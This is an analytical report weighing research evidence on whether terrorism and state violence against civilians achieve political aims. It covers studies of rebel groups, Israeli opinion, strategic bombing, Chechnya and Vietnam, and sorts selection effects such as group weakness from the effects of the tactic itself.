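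The essay's evidence includes the case of Black September, the Palestinian unit behind the attack on the Munich Olympics. Its parent organisation, Fatah, decided to shut it down in the 1970s but feared that its members would refuse to stop. A senior Fatah officer later told Bruce Hoffman that the leadership introduced the men to about a hundred young women in Beirut. Those who married received $3,000, a furnished apartment and a nonviolent job, and couples who had a baby within a year received another $5,000. According to the officer, every man married, and afterwards none would travel abroad for the organisation because they feared being arrested and losing their families.

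If the story is accurate, new relationships replaced the men's attachment to the unit even though the Palestinians still had no state. But the story comes from the man who helped devise the plan. The men also gained money, homes and safe jobs as well as wives. They had something to lose for the first time, which could discourage even a committed nationalist from risking prison.

Gwern's essay also quotes a more cautious 2012 article by Abrahms. In it, he gives a larger role to the possibility that terrorists overestimate what attacks on civilians can achieve, partly because successful guerrilla campaigns encouraged leaders such as bin Laden. He still lists the benefits of violence for a group's morale and membership as another explanation. Both explanations can be true at once, since members who enjoy each other's company have little reason to question whether their attacks are working.

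### What this would mean for the poor record

If people who want political results mostly choose other methods, the record of terrorism is the record of people who were not trying very hard to get those results. In the numerical example, anyone who valued the armed group's company at less than 15 units would choose the peaceful party. The armed group would therefore consist entirely of people who accepted a lower chance of political success in return for companionship.

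That example assumes that terrorism is the less effective method, so it does not make the tactic look better. Abrahms believes that attacks on civilians make governments less willing to grant concessions, and that many terrorists do not much mind this. Their indifference explains why they keep using a tactic that fails. It can also produce a selection effect of its own, because people who care more about staying together than about political goals may pass up chances of success that have nothing to do with terrorism.

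Suppose governments offer a partial settlement to 40 of every 100 campaigns, whatever their tactics. Campaigns whose members want results accept every offer, while campaigns whose members want to stay together accept one in ten. If all of the second kind use terrorism and none of the first kind do, the success rates will be 4 percent with terrorism and 40 percent without it. In the earlier notation, U₁ and U₀ are both 4 percent and N₀ is 40 percent, so selection accounts for the whole gap of 36 points.

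Weakness does not explain this result, since both kinds of campaign receive equally good offers, so comparing groups of equal strength would not remove the bias. Researchers would also have to compare groups whose members cared equally about political results, and how much members care is much harder to measure than the number of fighters or the territory a group holds.

Members' motives could also affect how much the tactic achieves. A group that hides its identity and makes no demands gives a government nothing to concede, so its failure is poor evidence about groups that make demands. But a group with clearer aims might still fail if it attacks civilians. In Abrahms's hostage experiment, killing the hostages reduced trust in the group even though its demand was specific.

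The argument can easily become circular. Abrahms treats the failure of terrorism as one reason to think that terrorists want something other than political results. If their lack of interest in results is then used to explain the failure, the failure cannot also be evidence for that explanation. The case has to rest on terrorists' other habits and on direct evidence about their motives.

Most of that direct evidence concerns why ordinary members joined, but leaders usually decide whether to accept a settlement or attack civilians. A recruit who followed his brother into a group may have no say in either decision. The selection claim holds only if leaders value the group's survival for its own sake, or fear that members will leave if the group makes peace.

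This view also requires terrorists to value companionship more than people who pursue the same cause peacefully. Friends and relatives bring people into churches, trade unions and political parties too, and many of those organisations achieve their aims. Sageman's biographies, Teymur's records and the Guantanamo files include no peaceful activists, so they cannot show whether companionship matters more to terrorists than to others who join political movements.

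## Whether terrorism still fails when groups of equal strength are compared

Comparing groups of equal strength is the most direct way to separate the harm terrorism does to a group's chances of success from the effect of the group's weakness. Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) makes that comparison for rebel groups in civil wars.

### Rebels who bombed civilians and rebels who did not

Fortna compared 104 rebel groups that fought in or after 1989. Of these, 24 used high-casualty terrorism, which she defines in her *Replication Data Notes for "Do Terrorists Win?"* as a systematic strategy of bombing civilian targets such as buses, restaurants and markets. This definition is narrower than the one used in this report. The other 80 groups may have killed civilians in other ways, for instance by massacring villagers, so Fortna is not comparing rebels who attacked civilians with rebels who spared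 them.

None of the 24 groups won its war outright. That alone proves little, because rebels of any kind seldom do. If each group had a 10 percent chance of winning, there would still be an 8 percent chance that none of them won.

Negotiated settlements are better evidence because rebels reach them more often. After Fortna adjusted for the rebels' strength and aims, the type of regime they fought and several other differences, the predicted chance of a settlement was 6.6 percent for rebels who did not use terrorism and 1.0 percent for those who did.

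These percentages are low partly because each covers one observation in the data, a stretch of fighting with its own start and end date, rather than a whole war. Fortna's notes give no standard length for these stretches, so the percentages are not necessarily yearly rates. The gap widens as a war goes on. Ignoring other ways the war could end, a 6.6 percent chance per stretch becomes about 50 percent over ten stretches, and a 1.0 percent chance becomes about 10 percent.

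Fortna also considered whether terrorism works better against democracies, whose leaders have to answer to frightened voters. It may do less badly there, but even there the rebels who used it did not win.

Wars also lasted longer when rebels used terrorism. This fits Fortna's view that terrorism helps groups survive more than it helps them win, but longer wars could instead lead to more terrorism. She classified each group by its conduct over the whole war, and a group that fights for 20 years has more time to begin a bombing campaign than one that wins or collapses within six months. Long wars would then involve more terrorism even if terrorism did nothing to prolong them. The same problem could make terrorism look less successful than it is, since some rebels may count as non-users only because they won before trying it.

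The result also depends on how seven borderline groups are classified. They bombed power stations, pipelines and bridges but rarely killed anyone, and Fortna's notes show that she counted them as non-users of terrorism. Two of them, the African National Congress and the FMLN, ended their wars through negotiation. Counting all seven as users would narrow the gap. Her choice fits the definition used here, since sabotage that spares people is not violence against civilians, but it means the result applies to deadly bombing campaigns and not to every group that a government has called terrorist.

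### What it means to hold strength constant

Holding strength constant means comparing groups that used terrorism with about equally strong groups that did not, and then averaging the differences in outcome. Fortna did this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each trait contributes to the outcome while the other traits stay the same. The gap between users and non-users remained, although it should have disappeared if weakness fully explained the poor record and she had measured weakness well.

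How much this proves depends on the measure of strength. Fortna took hers from a dataset by the political scientists David Cunningham, Kristian Gleditsch and Idean Salehyan, who rated rebels as much weaker than the government, weaker, equal, stronger or much stronger. No group in Fortna's data was much stronger, which leaves four levels. A group with 2,000 fighters and one with 15,000 could both count as "weaker" than the same army.

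Differences in size affect results. In *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)*, Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) recorded the size of rebel and government forces in each year from 1975 to 2014, and whether the rebels had a secure place to shelter. Rebels needed both a larger force and secure shelter inside the country to have a good chance of victory or concessions. Strength can also change a great deal during a war. The Tamil Tigers controlled territory and were negotiating for more autonomy in 2001, but the Sri Lankan army destroyed them eight years later.

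Suppose that, among groups rated "weaker", the larger ones have a 10 percent chance of a settlement and the smaller ones a 2 percent chance, whether or not they use terrorism. If 60 percent of non-users are large but only 20 percent of users are, non-users will average a 6.8 percent chance and users 3.6 percent. Terrorism would appear to cut the chance of a settlement almost in half, even though it had no effect and all the groups had the same strength rating.

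This could only happen, though, if groups that use terrorism were considerably weaker than non-users with the same strength rating. Fortna's later work found no consistent link between weakness and terrorism among rebels, which makes a large hidden difference in strength less likely.

The other adjustments are also rough. Fortna divided aims into independence, the transformation of society, and more moderate goals such as autonomy. For independence, she used a source that classified whole movements rather than individual groups. In her notes, she gives the example of the main rebel group in southern Sudan, which counts as seeking independence although for much of the war it said it wanted change within a united Sudan.

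There are also few groups to compare. Four levels of strength, three kinds of aim and two kinds of regime make 24 combinations, with an average of one group that used terrorism in each. Some combinations must contain few close matches or none. The regression fills these gaps by assuming, for instance, that being stronger helps separatists as much as it helps revolutionaries.

### Campaigns outside long civil wars

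Abrahms reached a similar conclusion in *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012), a study of 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups. He compared campaigns against civilian targets with campaigns against military ones, as in his 2006 article, but he also adjusted for differences between the groups. Campaigns against civilians were still less likely to win concessions.

He left out groups involved in long civil wars of attrition, so most of his campaigns should differ from Fortna's wars. The agreement between their findings is stronger evidence than if both had studied the same groups, and it suggests that the result is not limited to large rebel armies.

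Peter Krause had suggested that terrorist groups might fail because they are weak. Abrahms (2013) replied that many studies, including his own from 2012, had already controlled for weakness. Between them, these studies adjusted, imperfectly, for a group's membership, age, foreign support and use of suicide attacks. Abrahms says that terrorism lowered the odds of success even after these adjustments, whatever the groups demanded.

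Suicide attacks are an odd measure of capability here, because many of them are terrorism. Membership is a more sensible measure, but only if researchers count members before the violence begins. A group that starts with 1,000 members might bomb markets, lose 800 members who are disgusted by the killing, and fail. A researcher who compared it with other groups of 200 members would attribute its failure to its size, even though the bombings made it small.

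Abrahms argues that indiscriminate killing reduces support for the groups that do it and helps explain why terrorist groups have so few members. If he is right, controlling for a group's eventual size hides some of the harm that terrorism does to its chances of success. If a bombing campaign instead attracts recruits, controlling for size hides some of the campaign's benefit.

### African rebels who attacked more often

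Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, challenges these findings most directly. She followed 106 rebel groups in Africa from 1989 to 2010, 45 of which had used terrorism, and recorded whether each held formal talks with the government in a given month. She also counted the concessions governments made in response to the rebels' demands. The main analysis covers 2,220 monthly observations and adjusts for the rebels' strength, foreign support, mediation, battle deaths and other features of the war.

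Groups that carried out more attacks in one month were more likely to be in talks the next. The predicted chance of talks was about 30 percent after a month with no attacks, about 33 percent after a month with one, and 88 percent after a month with about 20. Twenty attacks is an extreme case, since the average was 0.36 a month.

Concessions followed the same pattern. Thomas's main model counts only concessions that met a demand substantially or in full. In that model, ten attacks in a month nearly doubled the number of concessions expected the next month. She also ran a version limited to political concessions, which excluded matters such as food, supplies and security arrangements. Ten attacks still raised the expected number by about 56 percent, so the finding is not limited to invitations and small favours.

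Thomas attributes this to what she calls the power to hurt. Governments do not want to negotiate with terrorists, because talks give the group legitimacy and may encourage others to copy it. But attacks, and the reprisals they provoke, can drive people towards the rebels, and talks become more attractive as the government loses its hold on the population.

Her recent example is Boko Haram, an Islamist group in Nigeria. In August 2013 it killed 44 people in a mosque. It was thought to regard the worshippers as government supporters. Nigerian forces had killed about 200 civilians in the town of Baga while pursuing the group, and its recruitment was rising. The government repeatedly offered to negotiate.

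### Why the two results conflict

Fortna and Thomas used the same scale of rebel strength, so its coarseness cannot explain why their findings differ. Their findings differ mostly because they made different comparisons.

| | Fortna | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 104 rebel groups in many regions | 106 rebel groups in Africa |
| Terrorism | Systematic, deadly bombing of public places | Any successful domestic attack on a non-military target |
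| Comparison | Users with non-users | Months after many attacks with months after few |
| Outcome | How the war ended | Talks and concessions the next month |
| Result | Fewer settlements and longer wars | More talks and more concessions |

Thomas counts attacks on government officials and property as terrorism, while this report counts them as guerrilla attacks. Officials and government property were among the most common targets in her data. Kalin, Pearson and Olson Lounsbery point out in *Reputation and Restraint* that some groups in the Global Terrorism Database, which Thomas used, do not specifically target civilians. Thomas's result may therefore partly reflect the success of attacks on the state.

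The two definitions also cover different ways of killing civilians. Thomas argues that rebels gain most from selective attacks, such as killing people who help the government, but accepts that indiscriminate attacks can backfire. Fortna counted only bombings of places like markets, where the attacker does not choose individual victims. Selective killing could help rebels control a population even if bombing markets turns it against them.

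Monthly data can also make a long failure look like a series of small successes. Suppose one group avoids terrorism, fights for 30 months, holds talks in nine of them and wins a settlement. Another bombs civilians, fights for 100 months, holds talks in 40 of them and then loses. The second group holds talks in a larger share of its months, 40 percent against 30, and contributes more months to the data. Terrorism would therefore look more effective in an analysis of talks, even though the group that avoided it ended the war with a better result.

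The attacks may not have caused the talks. Thomas recorded every month in which talks took place, not only the month in which they began. If rebels who are already in talks attack to improve their position, and the talks continue, the data will show attacks followed by talks even though the talks began first. Comparing talks with attacks in the previous month does not solve this problem.

Attacks may also be a sign of strength. A group on the offensive is likely to attack more targets of every kind, and the government may negotiate because it is losing ground to the group's soldiers. A four-level measure of strength would miss much of this monthly change. Thomas's models also do not adjust for every lasting difference between groups, so they partly compare busy, prominent groups with obscure ones that seldom attack and are not invited to talks.

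Kalin and colleagues suggest that popular support is one such difference. They expect governments to be more willing to negotiate with groups that provide public services, have ties to a political party or run their own media, unless those groups kill many civilians. People might shelter a popular group, which would let it attack often, and its following might also make the government willing to negotiate. An analysis that ignored popular support would wrongly attribute that willingness to the attacks.

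Thomas's study is good evidence that governments often negotiate with groups that use terrorism, whatever those governments say in public. Fortna's outcome is a better measure of political success because it shows what the rebels had when the fighting stopped.

### Comparing places within Israel

Researchers can avoid comparing different groups by comparing outcomes across places that the same groups attacked. *Does terrorism work?* (Gould and Klor, 2010) used surveys that asked Jewish Israelis, before each of the six parliamentary elections from 1988 to 2006, whether Israel should give up territory for peace. It compared how opinion changed in 18 parts of the country as the number of civilians killed there rose or fell.

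The attackers' strength, discipline and aims matter much less in this design, because Hamas was the same organisation whether it bombed Haifa or Tel Aviv. Gould and Klor also adjusted for lasting differences between places and for changes that affected the whole country, such as a new peace proposal. This let them test whether opinion moved differently in places that had suffered more.

Gould and Klor found that attacks first made local Israelis more willing to give up territory, then less willing as deaths mounted. When they instead assumed that each additional death had the same effect, they found no effect. The attacks in the year before the 2003 election made the median Israeli 4.2 percentage points more likely to support concessions.

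Support for concessions rose with the death rate up to about 0.05 deaths per 1,000 residents a year, then fell with each further death. At about 0.1 deaths per 1,000, support was back to where it would have been without attacks. (The paper gives the rates as "per capita", but its figures make sense only per 1,000 people.) The death rate had passed 0.05 in seven of the 102 combinations of place and election. Only in Jerusalem in 2003 had the attacks left people less willing to compromise than if there had been none.

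This reversal at high levels of violence is compatible with Abrahms's theory. Gould and Klor suggest that, as attacks continue, people may come to believe they face an extremist group that partial concessions will not satisfy. But the theory does not predict the far more common result, that earlier attacks made people more willing to compromise.

The result held in many checks, including when Jerusalem and Tel Aviv, which had suffered heavily, were left out, and when only 2003 and 2006 were used, because the wording of the question did not change between those years. The make-up of the local population did not change noticeably after attacks, so hardliners probably had not moved away. Local opinion at one election also did not predict where attacks would happen before the next, as it might have if the groups had chosen places where opinion was already softening.

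The main weakness of Gould and Klor's design is that it removes any effect shared by all Israelis. Suppose a bombing in Haifa reduces support for concessions by 6 points there, where people are more anxious for the violence to end, and by 10 points everywhere else in Israel. Gould and Klor would find a 4-point increase, although support had fallen everywhere. They conclude that terrorism moved the whole political landscape towards the Palestinians' demands, but their comparison measures only differences between places.

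The share of Israelis willing to give up territory rose from 39 percent in 1988 to 57 percent in 2006, and terrorism also increased over that period. But the Oslo Accords, the burden of the occupation and many other things could have caused the national trend, so Gould and Klor adjusted for it when estimating the effect of terrorism.

### Votes for the right

Evidence from elections seems to suggest that weakness alone does not explain why terrorism fails. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, found that an attack within three months of an Israeli election raised the local vote for right-wing parties by 1.35 percentage points. Abrahms cites such results to make this argument, since the attacks strengthen politicians who oppose concessions.

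Gould and Klor also found that attacks increased support for the right, but in their view the right-wing parties had themselves moved towards compromise, so a vote for them no longer meant the same opposition to compromise. In 1988 the platform of Likud, the main right-wing party, ruled out any territorial division or Palestinian state. By 2009 the party said it was prepared to give up territory for a reliable peace agreement.

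The differences between groups of Israelis give this reading some support. Attacks changed views on territory most among religious and less educated Israelis and those with family origins in Asia or Africa, who already tended to be on the right. The shift in votes to the right came mostly from secular and highly educated Israelis, who tended to be on the left. Those voters did not become less willing to give up land, and they may have wanted a tougher government to negotiate the same compromise.

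But the change in Likud's platform is a single national trend, and comparing places does not show that terrorism caused it. Berrebi and Klor also found that deaths affected votes well beyond the place where they happened. That makes it risky to treat the rest of the country as unaffected, and more likely that comparing places misses much of the public's response.

Both studies measure what voters thought or how they voted, not what their government conceded. Leaders can ignore a 4-point change in public opinion, especially if the voters who favour concessions also elect parties that are slower to make them. The Israeli evidence therefore seriously challenges the claim that attacks on civilians always harden opinion, but it is only weak evidence that such attacks bring political success.

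### Attacks that fail by chance

Chance can also help separate the effects of a tactic from the traits of the groups that use it. A bomb may explode on a full bus or an empty one for reasons unrelated to the group's strength or the government's intentions. Gould and Klor rely partly on this kind of chance, because the number of deaths in a place depends on how planned attacks turn out. But the number also depends on how many attacks the groups planned there and how well the police protected the area, so their study is not a pure natural experiment, in which chance alone decides who is affected.

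A closer approximation would compare attacks that succeeded with similar attacks that failed. The Global Terrorism Database has the data for this, since it records bombs that went off too early or were intercepted. Thomas left out these failed attacks because she wanted to measure the harm that rebels inflicted.

Including failed bombings would help check her result. If harm to the population leads governments to negotiate, talks should be more likely after a successful bombing than after a failed one by the same group. If talks are equally likely after both, they probably result from something that coincides with the attacks, such as a rebel offensive or the group's eagerness to negotiate.

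Skilled bombers make fewer mistakes and capable police intercept more attacks, so the best failures to compare with successful attacks would be accidents that could have happened to any group. Even then, the comparison would show only what one more successful attack achieves for a group that already uses terrorism. It would not show what the group would have gained by choosing a different tactic at the start, because the public learns what kind of group it is even when a bombing fails.

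### How large a hidden difference would have to be

Fortna's comparison leaves at least three traits largely unmeasured: discipline, desperation and leaders' private aims. A group whose leaders cannot enforce a ceasefire may both bomb civilians and fail to reach a settlement. Desperation could have the same effect. Aronson and colleagues suspect that it explains why governments that kill very large numbers of civilians tend to do badly in civil wars, and the same may be true of rebels. Leaders may also privately want more than they say, or prefer fighting to any compromise, in which case their group would look moderate in the data but turn down offers that other groups would accept.

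It is possible to work out how much one of these traits would have to matter to explain Fortna's result. Suppose that terrorism has no effect, and that a hidden trait alone lowers the chance of a settlement from 6.6 to 1.0 percent. The trait would have to be both very damaging and much more common among users of terrorism:

| Effect of the trait on the chance of a settlement | Share of non-users with the trait | Share of users who would need to have it |
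|---|---|---|
| Removes it entirely | 0% | 85% |
| Removes it entirely | 20% | 88% |
| Cuts it by 90% | 0% | 94% |
| Cuts it by 90% | 20% | 97% |
| Cuts it by 80% | 0% | More than 100%, so impossible |

Even if every group that used terrorism had the trait and no other group did, the trait would have to cut the chance of a settlement by 85 percent to explain their worse record. Poor discipline alone is unlikely to have so large an effect. A firm refusal to compromise could, because a group that rejects every offer cannot reach a settlement. But nearly all of the 24 groups that used terrorism would have to refuse compromise, and fairly few of the other 80.

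A weaker trait could still account for part of the gap. Suppose poor discipline halves the chance of a settlement and affects 80 percent of groups that use terrorism but only 20 percent of those that don't. The groups that used terrorism would have had a 4.4 percent chance of a settlement without it. Selection would explain 2.2 points of the 5.6-point gap, and terrorism the other 3.4. Several such traits could explain more, particularly if undisciplined groups also tend to be desperate.

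These calculations treat Fortna's percentages as exact, but 24 groups are too few for an exact estimate. If the true chance of a settlement for groups that use terrorism were 3 percent instead of 1, a trait found in all of them and in no other group would need to cut that chance by only 55 percent to explain their poorer record. Poor discipline or a strong reluctance to compromise could plausibly have an effect that large, though either would still have to be present in almost all the groups that use terrorism and almost none of the others.

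## Whether states and other strong actors gain by attacking civilians

If terrorism fails only because the groups that use it are weak or poorly controlled, strong and disciplined actors should do better with the same kind of violence. States are the obvious actors to check because they have bombers and artillery, they can keep attacking for years, and most of them control their forces far better than an underground group can. The relevant cases are those in which a state hurts civilians to make someone give in. Campaigns to exterminate a people or drive it off its land are a poor guide to coercion, because they can succeed without persuading anybody.

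### Bombing in wars between states

Pape studied air power before he turned to suicide attacks. *Bombing to Win* (1996) covers 33 campaigns between 1917 and 1991 in which a state used strategic bombing, or the threat of it, to make an opponent give up something important. He split some campaigns because circumstances changed partway through, which gave him 40 cases. A case counts as a success if the target met the demands before its final defeat. The bombing of Germany in 1945 counts as a failure because Germany fought on until the Allies had overrun it.

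Pape distinguished two ways bombing can coerce. Punishment hurts civilians until they or their leaders want to end the war. Denial damages the army and its supplies until the government can no longer get what it wants by fighting. He rated each target's vulnerability to both. Civilian vulnerability was high if at least 1 percent of the population might die despite the best precautions. Military vulnerability was high if the government could not be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory even with extra effort.

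| Civilian vulnerability | Military vulnerability | Successes, all cases | Successes without the four nuclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| High | Lower | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Lower | High | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Lower | Lower | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Coercion succeeded in 82 percent of cases when the target's military vulnerability was high and in 9 percent when it was not. Civilian vulnerability mattered much less. Excluding the nuclear cases, a third of attempts succeeded whether civilian vulnerability was high or low.

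The second row most closely matches terrorism, because the attacker could kill many civilians but could not make the enemy's military position hopeless. The six conventional cases are Italy's bombing of Ethiopia, Japan's bombing of China, the German Blitz on British cities, the Allied bombing of Germany up to 1944, the American bombing of Japan before August 1945 and the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan. All six attackers were vastly stronger than any terrorist group, and all failed to coerce their enemies.

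Six cases are a small sample: if punishing civilians worked one time in five, six failures in a row would still happen 26 percent of the time. The cases also cannot show that attacking civilians reduced the chance of success, because coercion failed in all 15 cases where neither civilians nor the army were very vulnerable, leaving no lower rate possible.

American bombing of North Vietnam failed from 1965 to 1968 but won concessions in 1972. The two campaigns are useful to compare because the attacker and the target were the same. Civilians in the North were, if anything, less exposed in 1972. But by then the North was fighting with regular divisions that needed heavy supplies, and Pape raises his rating of its military vulnerability from low to very high.

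The four nuclear cases are the exception. Japan surrendered in August 1945, China and North Korea settled in 1953, Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. In two of these cases, military vulnerability was not high, so Pape attributes the outcome to the danger civilians faced. There were other pressures too, such as American financial pressure on Britain over Suez. If Pape is right, threatening civilians can coerce when the threatened harm is large enough, and ordinary bombing fails partly because it threatens too little harm.

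Pape made the ratings himself, knowing how each case had ended. Someone who knows that a government gave in may be more likely to judge its military position hopeless, which would exaggerate the importance of denial. He also left out minor demands. In 1934, for example, Britain bombed Quteibi tribesmen in Aden to make their leaders pay a $500 fine and hand over men who had raided a caravan. His results therefore apply to large demands, such as giving up territory, and may understate how well violence works when the demand is small.

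*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) extended the count to every attempt at coercion through air power between 1917 and 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes its totals as 53 attempts and 19 successes (36 percent). Horowitz and Reiter used a statistical model to separate the effects of military vulnerability, civilian vulnerability and the target's type of government. Military vulnerability raised the chance of success, and civilian vulnerability had no clear effect. Because the study partly covers the same wars as Pape's, it is more a check on his method than independent evidence.

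The 36 percent is well above the success rates in most counts of terrorist groups. But it includes attempts that worked because the bombers were destroying an army, so the difference should not be credited to attacks on civilians.

### States that attack civilians because they are losing

States also select themselves into this violence. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Alexander Downes studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 to learn why governments target civilians, not whether it helps them. He found that they do so mainly when they are desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives in a long, costly war of attrition, or when they want to conquer and annex territory.

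A government that expects to win quickly has little reason to bomb cities, while one that is stuck or losing is more likely to try it. Desperation therefore biases the record in the same way as weakness does among terrorist groups. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, a later book, Downes argues that democracies have been especially prone to attack civilians when desperate. He also argues that the United States and its allies could avoid deliberately attacking civilians in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq because they were winning so fast.

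Pape lists Germany's attacks on Britain in 1944 and 1945, for example, as a failed attempt to get the Allies to soften their demand for surrender. By then Germany was losing on every front, and it would almost certainly have had to surrender on the same terms without the attacks.

The second motive biases the record the other way. An army that attacks the inhabitants of land it means to annex is often already winning, so the violence may look more useful than it was. A simple comparison of states that did and did not attack civilians could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the attacks. Pape's table partly avoids this problem by comparing cases in which the target's military position was similar, but his ratings are rough and each group contains few cases.

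We also cannot assume that these states were disciplined. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that a government with a weak military has less control over its soldiers, who become more desperate and less selective about whom they attack. Some state violence against civilians may therefore come from the same lack of control that researchers have found in militant groups. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing places within one war, as Gould and Klor did in Israel.

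### Random shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found an unusual opportunity for such a comparison in the second Chechen war. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian artillery at two bases shelled villages largely regardless of what the villagers or rebels were doing. One base, which accounted for 71 percent of the shelling, had a doctrine of firing at random times, for random periods, without evidence of enemy movement. Most of the shelling from the other base was due to accidents and drunken soldiers.

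If the Russians shelled villages at random, the villages they shelled should resemble the rest. Lyall checked this for 147 villages, 73 of which the Russians had shelled at least once. Population, altitude, poverty and other traits were little better than chance at predicting which villages were shelled.

He then paired each of 159 strikes with a similar village that the Russians had not shelled, matching also on recent rebel attacks and recent Russian raids. For each pair he counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves a drop of about half an attack per strike, or 24 percent. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the rebels had apparently not moved their attacks there.

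This result is hard to reconcile with the view that violence against civilians always strengthens resistance. Lyall suggests that villagers learned from the shelling that the rebels could not protect them and that having rebels nearby was dangerous. Villagers could then press the rebels to stop, or turn to the government.

The official purpose of random fire was to make it dangerous for rebels to move around. If it did, attacks could also have fallen because rebels stayed indoors, without any change in what villagers or rebels wanted. This would be small-scale denial and would not show that hurting civilians coerces anyone. Lyall's data cannot distinguish this explanation from his own, though attacks fell most clearly after strikes that killed or wounded people, which fits his somewhat better.

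He also warns against inferring who wins wars from what happens in 90 days, and notes that trying to win villagers over might have reduced attacks even more.

### Bombing in South Vietnam

Two studies of American bombing in South Vietnam reached the opposite result. The bombing was indiscriminate, in that pilots could not tell Viet Cong supporters from their neighbours, but there is no direct evidence that killing civilians was official policy across the South. It therefore resembled terrorism less closely than the Blitz did.

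Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, used American military records on more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. The researchers used American officers' regular assessments to place each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. They counted a hamlet as bombed if an air strike hit within two kilometres of its centre.

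Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still fully under their control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, about 39 percent of those bombed had moved towards the government by December, compared with nearly 50 percent of those not bombed.

These figures alone prove little, because the Americans mostly bombed places where the Viet Cong were strong. Fully insurgent hamlets suffered about ten times as many strikes as fully government-controlled ones. To try to account for this, Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, terrain and earlier levels of control. They also used instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. Their instruments were Viet Cong control in July and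 August, which predicted bombing in September. Both methods indicated that bombing increased Viet Cong control.

The instrument is questionable. It is valid only if, among hamlets with the same level of control in September, control in July and August affected control in December only through the bombing. But a hamlet the Viet Cong had run all summer may have been harder to win back than one they had entered in September. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, consider the assumption unlikely to hold and found a better source of chance variation.

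A computer program turned the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number before printing. Air Force planners used the printed score when allocating strikes. Hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure but appeared as a 2 and a 3. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were significantly more likely to be bombing targets than those just above it, though the two groups had been much alike before the scoring. The rounding had no effect during a trial in 1969, when the program calculated scores but nobody sent them out, as we would expect if the printed score made the difference.

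Dell and Querubin estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | Up 27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | Up 25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | Up 9 points |
| Local government collected taxes | Down 25 points |
| Residents took part in noncommunist civic groups | Down 13 points |

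Bombing a hamlet also made further bombing more likely, because the hamlet became less secure and its next score fell. Nearby villages showed little effect, and any effect usually made them less secure too, so the bombing did not frighten the neighbours into cooperating.

This is the best evidence in these studies that violence against civilians can harm a strong actor's cause. It comes from comparing near-identical hamlets, using a rounding rule that had nothing to do with American desperation or indiscipline.

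One reason for the failure may be that villagers could not make themselves safe by doing what the Americans asked. American aircraft dropped leaflets, one of which showed a ruined village with the warning, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this." Others told residents to ask the Viet Cong to leave. But unarmed villagers could hardly expel armed men, and those who stayed neutral could die anyway. Kocher and colleagues argue that when indiscriminate violence makes it unsafe to stay out of an insurgency, people have less to lose by joining it. Unlike Abrahms's argument that people infer aims from harm, this one would apply even if every villager knew exactly what the Americans wanted.

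Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Army relied on heavy firepower, while on the other, the Marines put small units in villages and spent more effort on schools, clinics and local security. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. This is weaker evidence than the rounding comparison because the Army and the Marines differed in other ways, but it does compare firepower with an alternative available to a strong military.

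### Why Chechnya and Vietnam differ

Kocher and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results conflict with Lyall's. The first is that he measured rebel attacks while they measured rebel control. A village can be quiet because the rebels have left or because they run it unopposed, so fewer attacks need not mean a weaker insurgency. This is a fair point about Chechnya, but it does not reconcile the studies, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing in Vietnam increased both attacks and rebel control. The second explanation is that Lyall studied a short period. That does not explain the difference either, because Kocher and colleagues found that bombing increased rebel control within about three months.

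Their other explanation is more promising. Chechen rebels fought in small groups organised mostly by village, so angry neighbours may have been able to restrain them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, and a single hamlet had little influence over them. On this account, hurting civilians works only where those civilians can make the fighters stop. But with only two wars to compare, many other differences between them could explain the results.

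The amount of violence may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace* reports on a study by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov, who used monthly records from Chechnya between 2000 and 2012 and then data from 71 other countries. He found that governments did worst with moderate repression, which angered people without destroying the rebels' ability to fight back. Very heavy repression could suppress a rebellion, but at that level a government may be killing or removing the people who sustain the rebels, which is closer to conquest than to coercion and which terrorist groups can rarely do.

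### How far this shifts the blame to the tactic

States have several advantages over terrorist groups. They can take by force what their enemies refuse to concede. Bombing failed to make Ethiopia or Germany yield, but Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936 and the Allies occupied Germany. Downes identifies other states that attacked civilians and won, including some that defeated insurgencies, but such victories do not show that the attacks helped. State leaders can also negotiate without hiding from the police. Because states can sign agreements and order their pilots to stop, a target has more reason to expect peace in return for concessions.

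All three advantages should make coercion easier, yet states achieved little by bombing cities. This is evidence against the view that terrorist groups fail only because they are weak, secretive or unable to keep a promise. A group that overcame those handicaps would still be using a method that has seldom won large concessions for anyone without nuclear weapons.

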